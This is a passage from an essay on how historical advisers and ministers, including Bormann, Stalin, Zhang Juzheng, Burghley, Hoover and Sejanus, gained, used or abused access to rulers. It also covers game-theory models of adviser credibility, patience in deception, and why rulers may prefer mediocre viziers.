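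Lammers's career shows how little power the formal job of intermediary gave him. In the autumn of 1939, when Hitler wanted doctors to start killing mentally ill patients, an adjutant's office telephoned a health official directly. Lammers objected to doing this without a law and drafted one. Hitler left him out from then on and gave the task to Philipp Bouhler, who ran a separate private chancellery. Lammers was a trained lawyer who knew the state administration far better than Bormann did, and he had the official right to carry papers to Hitler, but Bormann had the advantage of being with Hitler, who wanted him there.

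#### Did he change what Hitler decided?

Bormann lost at least one important argument. In 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached publicly against the killing of the disabled. Bormann and others wanted him hanged. Hitler and Goebbels concluded that hanging him would make him a martyr, so Hitler postponed the matter until after the war.

Bormann was on the winning side over the occupied East, but he and Hitler agreed on policy there. Erich Koch, who governed Ukraine with extreme brutality, was nominally subordinate to Rosenberg, who wanted a milder policy. Bormann supported Koch. Lammers testified that Hitler would not listen to Rosenberg's complaints, which left Koch free to carry on. Better access would have let Rosenberg complain more often, but nothing in Hitler's views suggests that Rosenberg would have won.

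Church policy is the best evidence that Bormann altered policy. Hitler was hostile to the churches but wanted to postpone a final reckoning until after the war. Bormann pressed the campaign against them anyway. Henry Picker, who recorded some of Hitler's table talk for Bormann, recalled that Bormann made him insert statements Hitler had not made. The historian Mikael Nilsson argues that Bormann wanted a record that would help him win disputes with other Nazi leaders. If so, he was using his position to fabricate Hitler's support as well as to pass on Hitler's actual wishes.

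He had no comparable part in starting the war. According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by the Mazal Library, he attended none of the important conferences at which Hitler revealed his plans for aggression, and he gained the necessary access only through his posts of 1941 and 1943. The judges acquitted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war and convicted him, in his absence, of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

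Speer later described Bormann as controlling all domestic affairs in practice. Speer was a rival with a reputation to repair, and he probably exaggerated, but Bormann did settle a great deal of business that Hitler had stopped following. His access to Hitler let him dominate that business, but gave him much less influence over the war, which Hitler cared about and had other informants on. Hitler never tried to dismiss him, and in his will called him "my most faithful Party comrade", so we can't tell whether Bormann could have been removed.

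### Stalin's Secretariat

In April 1922 the Russian Communist Party appointed Joseph Stalin general secretary. He formally answered to the Central Committee, which the party's congress elected, and was less clearly the servant of one ruler than Bormann was, especially after Lenin fell ill. The Secretariat helped decide who held posts in the provinces, and provincial leaders could influence who went to the congress. Stalin could therefore help choose the members of the committee he answered to.

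The post of secretary had not looked like a route to supreme power. The French communist Boris Souvarine, an early critic of Stalin, described a secretary's duties as handling mail, filing documents, sending out circulars and supervising staff. He added that Stalin's predecessors had done this without encroaching on the Central Committee. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes Stalin as a politician who gained great power before he gained fame.

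#### The loyal machine

The usual explanation of Stalin's power is that he filled the party with people who owed him their jobs. *Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) summarises the mechanism, which historians have called a "circular flow of power". Stalin appointed provincial party secretaries and gave them security in their posts, and in return they voted for him at party congresses. Those votes let him remove his rivals, and later anyone who doubted his policies.

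Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lenin's Succession* gives a version of this account. In it, Stalin's arguments about socialism damaged his main rival, Leon Trotsky, while he also brought trusted supporters of the party line into the central apparatus and tightened his hold on provincial appointments. The theory is attractive because it explains how a man with a dull job defeated better-known revolutionaries. It also makes Stalin a clear case of patronage as defined here.

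#### The overloaded office

In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, James Harris (2017) found very little evidence in the party's archives that Stalin chose officials for their loyalty to him. Stalin's office was hardly capable of selecting people that way. The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the middle of the 1920s, and most of the new members had little education. Stalin's staff had to set up basic records, find people for a fast-growing network of regional offices and teach them how to administer. One document in the Secretariat's files describes the Secretariat as assigning officials "completely blindly".

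He explains the secretaries' support for Stalin by what they stood to lose. In late 1923 Trotsky demanded that party members elect all their committees and that the party stop appointing officials from above. This might have worked in Moscow or Petrograd, but a provincial secretary was trying to restart a ruined economy with a tiny budget and few people who could keep accounts, while local officials feuded. These feuds could bring an organisation to a standstill, and the usual remedy was to transfer the people involved. Elections would have taken away that remedy and made the secretary's job depend on the members he was trying to manage.

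Stalin and his allies on the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party, told the secretaries that elections were fine in principle but premature. The secretaries gladly agreed. They kept supporting the majority's calls for unity as the dispute went on, and few objected when the party expelled Trotsky in 1927.

Harris explains the votes well, but we cannot fully establish from the archives what Stalin intended. An official who promoted a man for his loyalty would probably not record that reason in the man's file. An overloaded office can also choose fifty important secretaries carefully while assigning thousands of minor officials blindly. Stalin did not depend on the Secretariat alone, because he had sat on the Politburo since 1919 and also sat on the bureau that dealt with party organisation.

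Control of appointments did not protect three earlier secretaries who chose the unpopular side in a dispute. Nikolai Krestinsky, Yevgeny Preobrazhensky and Leonid Serebryakov ran the Secretariat together in 1920 and sided with Trotsky over the trade unions. At the congress of March 1921 they lost their posts and their seats on the Central Committee. However, they had less time than Stalin did to build a following, and their office was less developed than his.

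In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had concentrated immense power in his hands and suggested that the party find a way to remove him as general secretary. Stephen Kotkin, one of Stalin's biographers, doubts that Lenin wrote them. Lenin died in January 1924 before he could press the matter. When party leaders considered the notes that May, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev spoke up for Stalin because they feared Trotsky more and thought they could use Stalin. His provincial political machine may have helped him, but the support of these two powerful colleagues was enough on that occasion.

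#### Two routes through the same office

If the older view is right, routine administration leads to power when the administrator trades jobs for votes. A secretary who picked officials on merit and asked for nothing in return would have gained much less, and a ban on patronage would have stopped or at least slowed Stalin's rise.

Harris's account is more troubling for anyone who relies on such a ban. The secretaries backed Stalin because he defended the system that employed them, so he did not need to have appointed them personally or done them favours. An honest general secretary who thought elections premature might have won much of the same support. He would also have learned from his work what provincial officials wanted. Trotsky, who was ill for much of 1923 and often missed Politburo meetings, seems not to have understood what they wanted or not to have cared.

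Stalin used his position as party secretary for intrigue. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, describe the Secretariat as an invaluable source of information about what officials wanted, and say that he encouraged their dislike of party democracy in order to harass his rivals and limit the spread of their ideas. They still give machine politics a crucial part in his victory. On this evidence, he relied less on bribery than the usual account suggests, but he still manoeuvred against his opponents.

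At the end of the 1920s Stalin imposed industrial targets that the officials who had supported him could not meet. They had no safe way to object, because they had already helped to make it impossible to question the leadership's line.

### Zhang Juzheng

Zhang Juzheng was chief grand secretary from 1572 until his death in 1582. He controlled both access and appointments, and he used these powers to run one of the more successful governments of Ming China.

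The title of grand secretary gave its holder no right to command anyone, because Ming China had had no chancellor since the purge of Hu Weiyong. Emperors instead let a few scholars with this title draft replies to the papers that reached the throne. Palace eunuchs in the Directorate of Ceremonial then wrote out the approved replies in red ink, in the emperor's name. If a grand secretary was on bad terms with the Directorate, even his excellent drafts might never become orders.

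In 1572 the emperor died and a child, the Wanli emperor, succeeded him. Gao Gong, the chief grand secretary, was on bad terms with Feng Bao, the eunuch who headed the Directorate. Zhang and Feng worked together to bring Gao down, on the pretext that he had spoken disrespectfully of the boy. The boy's mother, Empress Dowager Li, backed them. *Empress Dowager Li and Zhang Juzheng's Reformation* credits her with ending the struggle between the grand secretaries and the eunuchs and with giving Zhang the authority to carry out reforms.

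Zhang created few new institutions, and mostly made officials do what the law already required. Every county and prefecture had to report monthly and half-yearly on work such as collecting taxes and suppressing bandits. He audited the accounts, cut unnecessary expenses and pursued unpaid taxes. He supported the spread of a simpler system that replaced many payments in goods and labour with silver, and in 1581 he ordered the first national land survey in centuries. The dynasty seldom had any reserves, but under Zhang it stored enough grain for nine years around the capital and 6 million taels of silver, more than 200 tonnes, in the Ministry of Revenue. His attempt to get people to use new copper coins failed, and one provincial mint produced 5% of what he had planned.

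Zhang also chose his colleagues in the Grand Secretariat and put followers into other important posts. Some were very good. Qi Jiguang, whom he kept in command on the northern border, was among the best generals of the century. But Zhang also placed his own people in the Censorate, whose job was to investigate officials and report their misconduct to the emperor.

Zhang's father died in 1577, and the law required Zhang to leave office and mourn for more than two years. He asked to go, but the fourteen-year-old emperor refused, officially because he needed Zhang for his approaching wedding. Contemporaries generally thought Zhang could have got permission if he had really wanted it. When officials protested, the emperor had the loudest of them beaten. Zhang then held a special evaluation of senior officials, which removed about fifty of his opponents.

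The emperor's refusal is weaker evidence that Zhang was indispensable than it appears, because the boy had learned most of what he knew about government from Zhang. The other two people he relied on, his mother and Feng Bao, were Zhang's allies, so nobody close to the emperor had much reason to explain how the government could run without Zhang.

The emperor found out after Zhang died in July 1582. Within months he had sent Feng Bao away to Nanjing, and Zhang's supporters were losing their posts. In 1584 he stripped Zhang of his titles and confiscated the family's property. Zhang's eldest son killed himself, and ten members of the family starved to death in a house where officials had confined them. The emperor was particularly angry because Zhang had made him live frugally while living in luxury himself. The search produced much less gold and silver than he expected, so Zhang's accusers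 had probably exaggerated his fortune.

#### Could the reforms have passed without the alliance?

Any grand secretary would have needed some agreement with the Directorate, since its eunuchs wrote the emperor's approvals in red ink. When the emperor was a child, a minister also needed the consent of the emperor's mother, who came closest to having a ruler's power to refuse. The dowager's support for Zhang was therefore mostly the ordinary trust that a principal places in a servant. His dealings with Feng Bao are harder to defend, because the two men used a pretext to remove one of Zhang's colleagues.

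Some of the programme might have gone ahead under Gao Gong, an able administrator who had worked with Zhang on the peace with the Mongols in 1571. Provinces had also begun to convert their taxes into silver long before either man took charge. The strict reporting system seems less likely to have survived under Gao, because it made work and trouble for nearly every official in the country, and they had many ways to complain to the throne. Zhang could keep it going for ten years because he and Feng handled the complaints.

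According to the encyclopedia entry *Zhang Juzheng*, his changes failed after his death because he had not sought the support of the people or the bureaucracy. He probably could not have persuaded officials to welcome deadlines and the collection of old tax debts. The alliance let him act without their consent, but only while he was alive. His successors closed most of the provincial mints and relaxed the pressure on officials. The land survey lasted better, although he never finished it, because local governments found it useful whoever was in power.

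The alliance was probably necessary for the harshest reforms, and Zhang's competence explains why they filled the treasury. His following did not protect his family and may have provoked the emperor, though data on many officials with followings are better evidence of that than one career.

### Where honest service stops

Keeping people and papers away from a ruler can be honest, because the ruler usually wants it done. A king who has time to read only ten letters out of a hundred needs a secretary to reject the other ninety. The secretary serves him honestly if he picks the ten the king would have picked and the king knows roughly what happens to the rest. A law can even set the rules, as the Prussian order of 1852 did for ministers' access to the king. Selecting letters becomes deception when the secretary withholds one because of what the king might do after reading it.

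Complaints about the secretary himself are a good test of his honesty, because he has an obvious reason to lose complaints that the king would want to see. An honest secretary would pass them on unopened or arrange for someone else to receive them. When summarising a dispute, he would also give the king the strongest case against his own advice, and he would let ministers check his summaries of their requests.

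By this standard, Bormann may have been serving Hitler honestly when he kept Rosenberg out, since Hitler was tired of Rosenberg and did not want to hear him, but the invented table talk was a deception. Honesty towards a ruler does not necessarily benefit anyone else, and it did not protect the people of Ukraine.

Appointments are harder to judge from outside. A minister who fills an office with able people who agree with him may think his policy is right, as Skelton seems to have done. But if he alone can promote them, he has a personal following, even if they are all excellent. A ruler can prevent this by choosing from several candidates and promoting or dismissing appointees without asking the minister. The provincial secretaries Harris describes are a harder case, because they and Stalin shared an interest without either side having to arrange it. A ruler could guard against that only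 by noticing how much officials as a whole had come to depend on one man's policy.

An honest minister would leave some appointments, such as those of censors, to somebody else. When Zhang put his followers into the Censorate, he was choosing the people who were supposed to report on him to the emperor, and each appointment closed off a way for complaints about him to reach the throne. Even if he had picked upright men, the emperor would have had to take his word for it.

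## Deception and threats

A minister's honest record doesn't prove that he is loyal, though a king who has to take his word for something will usually look at that record. A treasurer who meant to ruin the king might give true figures for twenty years, if he was patient enough, so that the king would believe a false one in the twenty-first.

### Why an enemy tells the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Anyone can claim to be a friend, so an adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can also build credibility this way, telling the truth until one lie would gain him more than staying trusted would. He then tells that lie and loses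 the decision-maker's trust.

Suppose a king faces ten yes-or-no decisions. In each of the first nine, the right choice gains him 1 and the wrong choice loses him 1. The tenth is whether to go to war, and it gains or loses him 50. The adviser knows the right answers, while the king can only guess, which gains him nothing on average. The king learns the result of each decision before he makes the next. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend and a 20% chance that he is an enemy who gains whatever the king loses.

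An enemy who lies about the first decision gains 1, but the king finds out and never listens to him again. If he tells the truth nine times, he loses 9, then lies about the war and gains 50, which leaves him 41 ahead. In general, he should lie as soon as

2x > V

Here x is the size of the current decision, and V is what the adviser can expect from later decisions if the king still trusts him. The x is doubled because he gains x by lying and loses x by telling the truth. At the first decision, 2x is 2 and V is 42, so he tells the truth. At the tenth, V is 0, so he lies.

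The king has heard nine correct answers. A friend would have given the same nine, so he has learned nothing from them about the adviser's motives, and the chance that the adviser is a friend is still 80%. He is right to follow the advice about the war, because on average it gains him 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. But one king in five in this position loses 50, and that king's adviser has the same record as the other four advisers.

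An honest record would be stronger evidence of good intentions if enemies were impatient. If each enemy had a one-in-five chance of lying about each small decision, only about 13% of enemies would get through nine decisions without lying. Nine correct answers would then raise the king's confidence from 80% to about 97%. Real enemies presumably vary in patience, so a long honest record is some evidence of good intentions. That evidence is weakest for the largest decisions, because a patient enemy would save a lie for one of those.

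Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, found a similar danger in a model of reputation. The model fits, for example, a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. Once the agency's reputation is very good, more honesty adds little to it. The agency then exaggerates every low risk, and the public still believes the agency.

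A king can still benefit from an enemy who waits before betraying him. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills a post for five terms. A dull candidate is worth half a unit a term. An abler one is worth a full unit if he follows the board's policy and nothing if he follows his own. The board thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate shares its aims, so it would hire the dull one for a single term. Over five terms, it should start with the abler one. Even if he is hostile, he follows the board's policy for three terms to protect his reputation, and has an even chance of following it in the fourth. The board can expect about 4.2 units in all, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate.

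The king can also make waiting less attractive by dividing the large decision into steps. Suppose he can go to war in ten steps worth 5 each and see how each turns out before taking the next. An enemy could then gain only 5 before the king found him out, which is not enough to make up for nine honest answers. He would do better to lie about the first small decision, and the king would lose only 1 before discovering him.

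Sobel's friend always tells the truth, but Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that a real friend might lie. Suppose a king suspects that his adviser takes money from Spain. If the adviser recommends peace with Spain, the king will trust him less, even if peace turns out to be the right choice. An adviser who cares only about the king's interests may therefore recommend war against his own judgement, so that the king will listen to him on other matters later.

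Few ministers are enemies in Sobel's sense. Most share most of the ruler's goals but disagree about a few. William Cecil, for example, disagreed with Elizabeth I about whether to execute her cousin Mary, Queen of Scots, a decision that nobody could carry out in stages or reverse.

### Burghley and the death warrant

Cecil became Elizabeth's principal secretary when she took the English throne in 1558. She made him Lord Burghley in 1571 and lord treasurer in 1572, and he served her until he died in 1598. The London Review of Books' *Burghley*, a review of Stephen Alford's biography, describes the memoranda in which Cecil set out the arguments for and against a policy, often ending with a compromise. He worked hard and knew a great deal, but he lost some of the arguments he cared about most. He wanted Elizabeth to marry and have an heir, and she never did. In 1572 he wanted her to execute Mary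 Queen of Scots, and she refused.

Mary was a Catholic with a claim to the English throne. She had fled to England in 1568 after losing her own, and Elizabeth had kept her prisoner ever since. In 1586 the government uncovered a plot to murder Elizabeth and free Mary. A court found that Mary had taken part, and Parliament asked Elizabeth to execute her.

Elizabeth was already at war with Spain and afraid of provoking France and Scotland too. Thrush (2022) explains in *Execution or murder?* that she wanted somebody to kill Mary privately, so that she could blame an over-zealous subject. Many of her subjects had sworn the Bond of Association, an oath to kill anyone who tried to murder her. Burghley had helped to devise the bond, but he wanted a public execution. When Parliament was preparing its petition, he crossed out a long passage about the bond in case it encouraged the queen to wait for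 a volunteer.

#### Ten days in February

Much of the story comes from William Davison, the junior of the queen's two secretaries. He wrote several accounts while in prison and trying to clear himself, and they differ in places. Folgerpedia's *1587*, a day-by-day record of the court, combines them with other people's letters.

According to Davison, Elizabeth signed the death warrant on 1 February 1587. She told him to get it sealed, send it off quickly and not trouble her about it again until it was done. She also had him and the other secretary, Francis Walsingham, write to Mary's gaoler, Sir Amias Paulet, to complain that he had not found a way to shorten Mary's life. Paulet refused to commit murder. The next morning Elizabeth sent Davison a message to delay sealing the warrant, but he had already had it sealed, and she asked him why he had hurried. Davison suspected that she was looking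 for a way to blame someone else. He told Burghley that he would not send the warrant on his own responsibility.

On 3 February Burghley called the council to his room, read out the warrant for Mary's execution and advised the councillors to send it together without going back to the queen. They agreed. Burghley wrote the covering letters, and a clerk set off with them. On 7 February Elizabeth told Davison it was a shame that nobody had executed Mary yet, and suggested another letter to Paulet. Davison replied that none was needed, but did not mention that the warrant had gone. Mary was beheaded the next day. Burghley had the news by the morning of 9 February but kept it from Elizabeth, who heard it that evening from somebody else.

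Burghley's papers support the main point. British History Online's *Cecil Papers* includes a memorandum, dated the day before the council met, that Walsingham drew up and Burghley annotated. It proposes that the lords at court "give out that there will be no execution". In a draft defence of the council, Burghley admitted that the councillors had agreed not to tell the queen "until it were done". The admission is believable because it conceded what had angered her, though it also spread the blame across the whole council.

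The councillors' silence was deception because they kept quiet mainly out of concern that Elizabeth might stop the execution, which she had already put off for months. They could say that she had asked not to hear any more, since she had hinted that she would rather not know.

#### Who paid for it

Elizabeth wept, rebuked the council and said she had given express orders not to send the warrant. She was angriest with Burghley and Davison. She sent Davison to the Tower. In March a court fined him 10,000 marks (more than £6,600) and let her decide how long he would stay in prison. He left the Tower after about a year and a half but never worked as secretary again.

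Elizabeth banished Burghley from her presence, and he wrote her one pleading letter after another. Her displeasure lasted for months, but *Execution of Mary Queen of Scots* describes her as still keeping up "the farce of Burghley's disgrace" in late May. By July she was staying at his country house. He lost none of his offices and remained treasurer for another eleven years.

Davison had been secretary for only about five months, so Elizabeth could easily replace him. Burghley was much harder to replace, because he ran her finances during a war and remembered nearly thirty years of her business. But Davison was also easier to blame, because she had put the warrant into his hands. The other councillors who had signed the letters got off lightly, though most of them were easier to replace than Burghley.

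Thrush thinks the affair worked out rather well for Elizabeth, since the council had rid her of Mary and left her able to deny responsibility. That would help to explain why Burghley recovered. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) summarises models like Sobel's, in which an adviser who exploits trust destroys it. Burghley chose a very large matter on which to deceive the queen, as Sobel's enemy would have done, but he did it to protect her life, and she knew that.

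#### Did he need to manage her?

Some historians see a pattern of intrigue behind Burghley's long tenure. History Today's *Stanley, York and Elizabeth's Catholics* describes the council's dispatch of Mary's death warrant as almost a coup. John Guy's biography of Mary presents Burghley as working against her behind Elizabeth's back from the 1560s, and as publishing letters he knew had been doctored to incriminate her. In Alford's more cautious account, Burghley believed that a parliament could lawfully depose a monarch, and treated Mary's death as a legitimate answer to a danger to the state.

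The London Review of Books doubted parts of Guy's case. Guy supposes that Cecil was a good enough linguist to see that the letters were false, but Cecil trusted his French so little that he negotiated with French ambassadors in Latin. Mary also lived unharmed for more than a decade after the Ridolphi Plot of 1571, another conspiracy against Elizabeth. If Cecil could have managed Elizabeth at will, Mary would probably have died in 1572.

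Patronage does not explain Burghley's tenure well either. He had plenty to give as treasurer and as head of the Court of Wards, which controlled the lands and marriages of underage heirs. But for most of the reign he had powerful competitors, above all Robert Dudley, earl of Leicester, who shared Elizabeth's love of hunting and the theatre. The historian J. E. Neale argued that she deliberately spread her favours among rivals. Burghley's family, the Cecils, came close to monopolising patronage only in the 1590s, after Leicester, Walsingham and several other leading councillors had died. By then Burghley had been in office for more than thirty years.

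His position seems to have come from his work and from a relationship with Elizabeth that began when she was a girl. He knowingly risked that position in the concealment of 1587 because he wanted Mary dead.

### J. Edgar Hoover

J. Edgar Hoover became director of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in 1924 and held the job until he died in May 1972. He served eight presidents, any of whom could have dismissed him. He was more an agency head than an adviser, and he did not dominate presidents' decisions outside the agency's work. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War although Hoover opposed it. But at least one president wanted to dismiss Hoover and did not dare, so Hoover is a better test of what threats can do than a minister who kept his ruler happy.

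#### The case for blackmail

The popular explanation for Hoover's long tenure is that he held damaging information about everybody. Biographies by Curt Gentry (1991) and Anthony Summers (1993) both attribute much of his survival to his secret files. William Sullivan, once one of the FBI's most senior officials, said that if agents came across something embarrassing about a senator's family, the FBI would send a man to tell the senator and assure him that it would go no further. By Sullivan's account, the visitor made no threat, but the senator did what Hoover wanted from then on. Hoover forced Sullivan out in 1971, so Sullivan had reason to make him look bad.

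The best-known documented case involves John F. Kennedy. In February 1962 Hoover sent a memorandum to Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and to a White House aide. It reported that Judith Campbell, who had been telephoning the White House, was also in touch with the Chicago gangster Sam Giancana. On 22 March Hoover had lunch with the president. A Senate committee reported in 1975 that the last recorded call between Campbell and the White House was a few hours after the lunch. Nobody knows what the two men said to each other. An honest director would also have warned the president about Campbell, but the warning let Kennedy know how much Hoover knew.

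Hoover's FBI was much cruder with people outside the government. It recorded Martin Luther King Jr. with women in hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a tape with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Agents also visited people who had repeated rumours that Hoover was gay. These were threats, but neither King nor the people who repeated the rumours had the power to dismiss Hoover.

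Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed his personal files after his death. She told a congressional committee that they contained only private correspondence. A separate set of about 17,000 pages, which Hoover had kept locked in his office, survived and includes material on politicians' private lives. The files Gandy destroyed may or may not have contained more damaging secrets.

#### Gage's argument

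In *G-Man* (2022), the historian Beverly Gage argues that J. Edgar Hoover lasted mainly because powerful people and ordinary voters wanted him there. In *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage* (Kabaservice, 2022), she described him as a man with a huge political base, not a rogue who bullied everyone in secret. He started as a reformer who brought professional methods to a small, scandal-ridden bureau. Roosevelt gave the bureau much wider powers over crime and assigned it to watch fascists and communists, and it quadrupled in size during the war. Presidents and attorneys general knew about Hoover's surveillance methods, and almost none objected until late in his career.

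FBI director J. Edgar Hoover was very useful to Lyndon Johnson. In 1964, Johnson exempted Hoover from the rule that would have made him retire at 70. At the Democratic convention later that year, a special FBI squad spied on civil rights activists and reported to Johnson.

The public liked Hoover too. The New Republic's review of Gage's book cites a mid-century Gallup survey in which only 2% of people strongly objected to him. In 1964, after he had called King "the most notorious liar in the country", nearly eight in ten Americans still backed him. Liberals saw him as a careful professional compared with Senator Joseph McCarthy, while conservatives admired his campaign against communism.

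Gage's argument fits Kennedy's first decision about Hoover better than the blackmail account does. Two days after narrowly winning the 1960 election, Kennedy announced that he was keeping Hoover. Dismissing one of the most admired men in the country would have been a bad start for a president with such a small majority. But the FBI had recorded Kennedy with a suspected German spy during the war, so fear may have influenced the decision even then.

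Gage told Kabaservice that the files were certainly one source of Hoover's power, though not the only one, and that both Kennedy and Richard Nixon were nervous about them. She claims less than The New Republic's reviewer, who thinks she has demolished the idea that the files kept Hoover in office. Her emphasis on public support is not entirely new, since Richard Gid Powers's 1987 biography had made Hoover's fame as a popular hero a central theme.

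Support and blackmail are also hard to separate in Hoover's case, because some of the secrets he held concerned things presidents had asked him to do. Each wiretap he installed for a president pleased that president and gave Hoover something to reveal. His popularity also depended partly on secrecy. The people who backed him in 1964 did not know about the tape he had sent to King, or about his programme to disrupt political groups with forged pamphlets and anonymous letters.

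#### Nixon tries to ease him out

Nixon and Hoover were old friends, but they fell out after Nixon became president. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan to use burglary and mail-opening against the radical left. Hoover objected and wanted written authorisation for such operations, and Nixon withdrew the plan. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole files that showed how the bureau spied on students and Black organisations. Newspapers published the files, and Democrats who hoped to run for president attacked Hoover openly.

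By that summer Nixon wanted a new director. In September he invited Hoover to breakfast at the White House, hoping Hoover would offer to resign. According to Nixon's memoirs, Hoover said he would go if the president thought his staying would hurt the 1972 re-election campaign. Nixon would have had to ask him outright, and he did not. He discussed the problem with his advisers again in October and still did nothing.

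Gage gives several reasons why Nixon did not force Hoover out. Hoover was still popular with conservatives, whose votes Nixon needed, and the two men had a long history. Hoover had also tapped the telephones of White House staff and journalists at the request of Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, and the FBI had kept the records. Nixon told his staff that Hoover, if forced out, might bring the whole temple down around him.

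In July 1971 Sullivan warned the administration that Hoover might use the wiretap records against Nixon, and he helped get them moved out of the FBI. The White House therefore probably had the records before the breakfast in September, yet Nixon still could not bring himself to ask Hoover to resign. Either something else worried him more, or he realised that Hoover could talk about the wiretaps without the records.

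By 1971 Hoover had become impossible to remove, as Skelton, Hankey and Burghley never were. A threat works by raising C, what a ruler stands to lose by replacing an adviser. Nixon expected to lose conservative votes and face exposure if he removed Hoover, and we can't tell whether either prospect alone would have stopped him. There is no good evidence that Hoover ever threatened Nixon explicitly. As Gage points out, a man in Hoover's position doesn't need to have damaging information as long as people think he might.

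Hoover was appointed at 29 because he seemed clean and efficient, and he became powerful by doing what presidents wanted, not through his files. Fear of what he knew probably helped him most at the end of his career, when his popularity was falling. His campaigns against King and the left served his own political beliefs and did little to keep him in office.

### Sejanus

Lucius Aelius Sejanus's power rested on soldiers rather than on files like Hoover's. Under the emperor Tiberius, he commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard and the strongest force in the city of Rome. His father had commanded it before him, and the two shared the post for a time after Tiberius came to power in 14 CE. Sejanus later moved its scattered units into a single camp on the edge of the city. Tiberius called him the partner of his labours. In 26 CE the roof of a cave fell in while they were dining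 there, and Sejanus shielded the emperor with his body. Tiberius left Rome that year and soon settled on the island of Capri, so Sejanus controlled much of what the emperor heard.

The historian Tacitus, writing more than eighty years later, loathed Sejanus and blamed his rise on the gods' anger at Rome. He accused Sejanus of poisoning the emperor's son Drusus in 23 CE and of plotting against other members of the imperial family. But the poisoning story came out only eight years after Drusus died, from Sejanus's former wife and from slaves under torture. Velleius Paterculus praised Sejanus warmly, but he had every reason to because he wrote while Sejanus was still in power. Even Tacitus admitted that Sejanus was energetic and watchful, although he added that such qualities are harmful in a man who wants a throne.

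Tacitus's account of Sejanus's fall is lost, and the fullest surviving one is by Cassius Dio, who wrote about two centuries later. In 31 CE Tiberius made Sejanus consul alongside himself, then secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. On 18 October Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him the powers of a tribune, which emperors gave to their chosen partners. Sejanus went happily into the Senate. Macro then showed his own appointment to the guardsmen outside, promised them money and sent them back to their camp, while the city's night watch surrounded the building. In the letter, Tiberius rambled for a long time before ordering Sejanus's arrest, and Sejanus was dead by the end of the day.

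The guardsmen had obeyed Sejanus because the emperor had put him in charge and paid their wages, so the emperor could transfer their obedience with a letter and a bonus. Tiberius later gave each of them 1,000 denarii for not taking Sejanus's side. He had not been sure of them beforehand, and according to Dio and the biographer Suetonius he kept ships ready in case he had to flee. He also used Sobel's method against his own adviser, by honouring Sejanus until the one day when deceiving him was to Tiberius's advantage.

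Sejanus probably owed his position mostly to hard work, his father's post and apparent loyalty. His intrigues may have removed some rivals, though Tacitus is a poor guide to how many, and they did not protect him. Command of the Guard made him harder to dismiss but also more dangerous to keep. Hoover was 76 when Nixon gave up trying to remove him, so Nixon could wait. Tiberius was over 70 and much older than Sejanus, so waiting would not have helped him.

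## Whether skill protected advisers or endangered them

Tacitus thought that Sejanus's energy and watchfulness made him more dangerous. If he was right, skill protects an adviser because the ruler would lose more by replacing him, but it also gives the ruler a reason to get rid of him because it makes him more dangerous. Economists have modeled when the danger outweighs the loss, and political scientists have tallied what happened to hundreds of officials.

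### A vizier who can judge a plot

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler, a vizier, and an enemy who wants to overthrow the ruler. The enemy offers the vizier a reward for changing sides. The enemy knows whether he is strong enough to win, but the ruler does not, and the vizier can't rely on the enemy's word because a weak enemy would also claim to be strong. The vizier has to judge the enemy's strength himself, and the abler he is, the more often he judges correctly.

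An adviser who is a poor judge of plots has good reason to stay loyal, because he cannot tell a promising conspiracy from a hopeless one, and joining a hopeless one would probably get him killed. A good judge can turn down the hopeless ones and wait for one that will succeed. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column in The Moscow Times, one of the two economists wrote that competent candidates tend to recognise the leader's weaknesses and switch sides. The economist also described the model as a toy, useful for seeing roughly how something works but not for precise estimates.

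A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a ruler might prefer the weaker candidate. Say the enemy is strong 30% of the time. A vizier who stays loyal keeps the ruler on the throne and earns 10. If he joins a strong enemy, the ruler falls and the vizier earns 40. If he joins a weak enemy, the plot fails and he loses 40. A dull vizier who can't tell the two apart can expect this much from joining:

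0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 40 = −16

A vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones does better to take the safe 10. An able vizier who can always tell them apart joins every strong enemy and no weak ones, so he betrays the ruler 30% of the time.

Keeping the throne is worth 100 to the ruler. After ordinary pay, the dull vizier's work adds 20 and the able one's adds 40. The ruler gets 120 for certain with the dull vizier, but with the able one he has only a 0.7 chance of getting 140, for an expected value of 98. The able vizier's extra work is worth 20, but the danger he brings has an expected loss of 0.3 × 140 = 42, so he fails the condition for keeping an adviser.

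To buy the able man's loyalty, the ruler would have to match the enemy's offer of 40, paying 30 more than ordinary pay for extra work worth 20. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler can hand out rewards only if he survives. If a strong enemy would win half the time even against a loyal vizier, the ruler would have to promise 80 to match an offer of 40.

A more secure ruler has more reason to choose an able vizier. If the enemy is strong only one time in ten, the ruler can expect 0.9 × 140 = 126 from the able vizier, more than the 120 from a mediocre one. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak and vulnerable dictators to settle for mediocre servants.

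The able vizier in this example accepts any bribe that leaves him better off. Some able candidates would refuse on principle, but the ruler may not know which. With these numbers, the ruler should hire an able man only if he thinks more than about 52% of able candidates are honest. An honest, able candidate can therefore lose the post because of what other able candidates would do in it, and he has no quick way to prove he is different.

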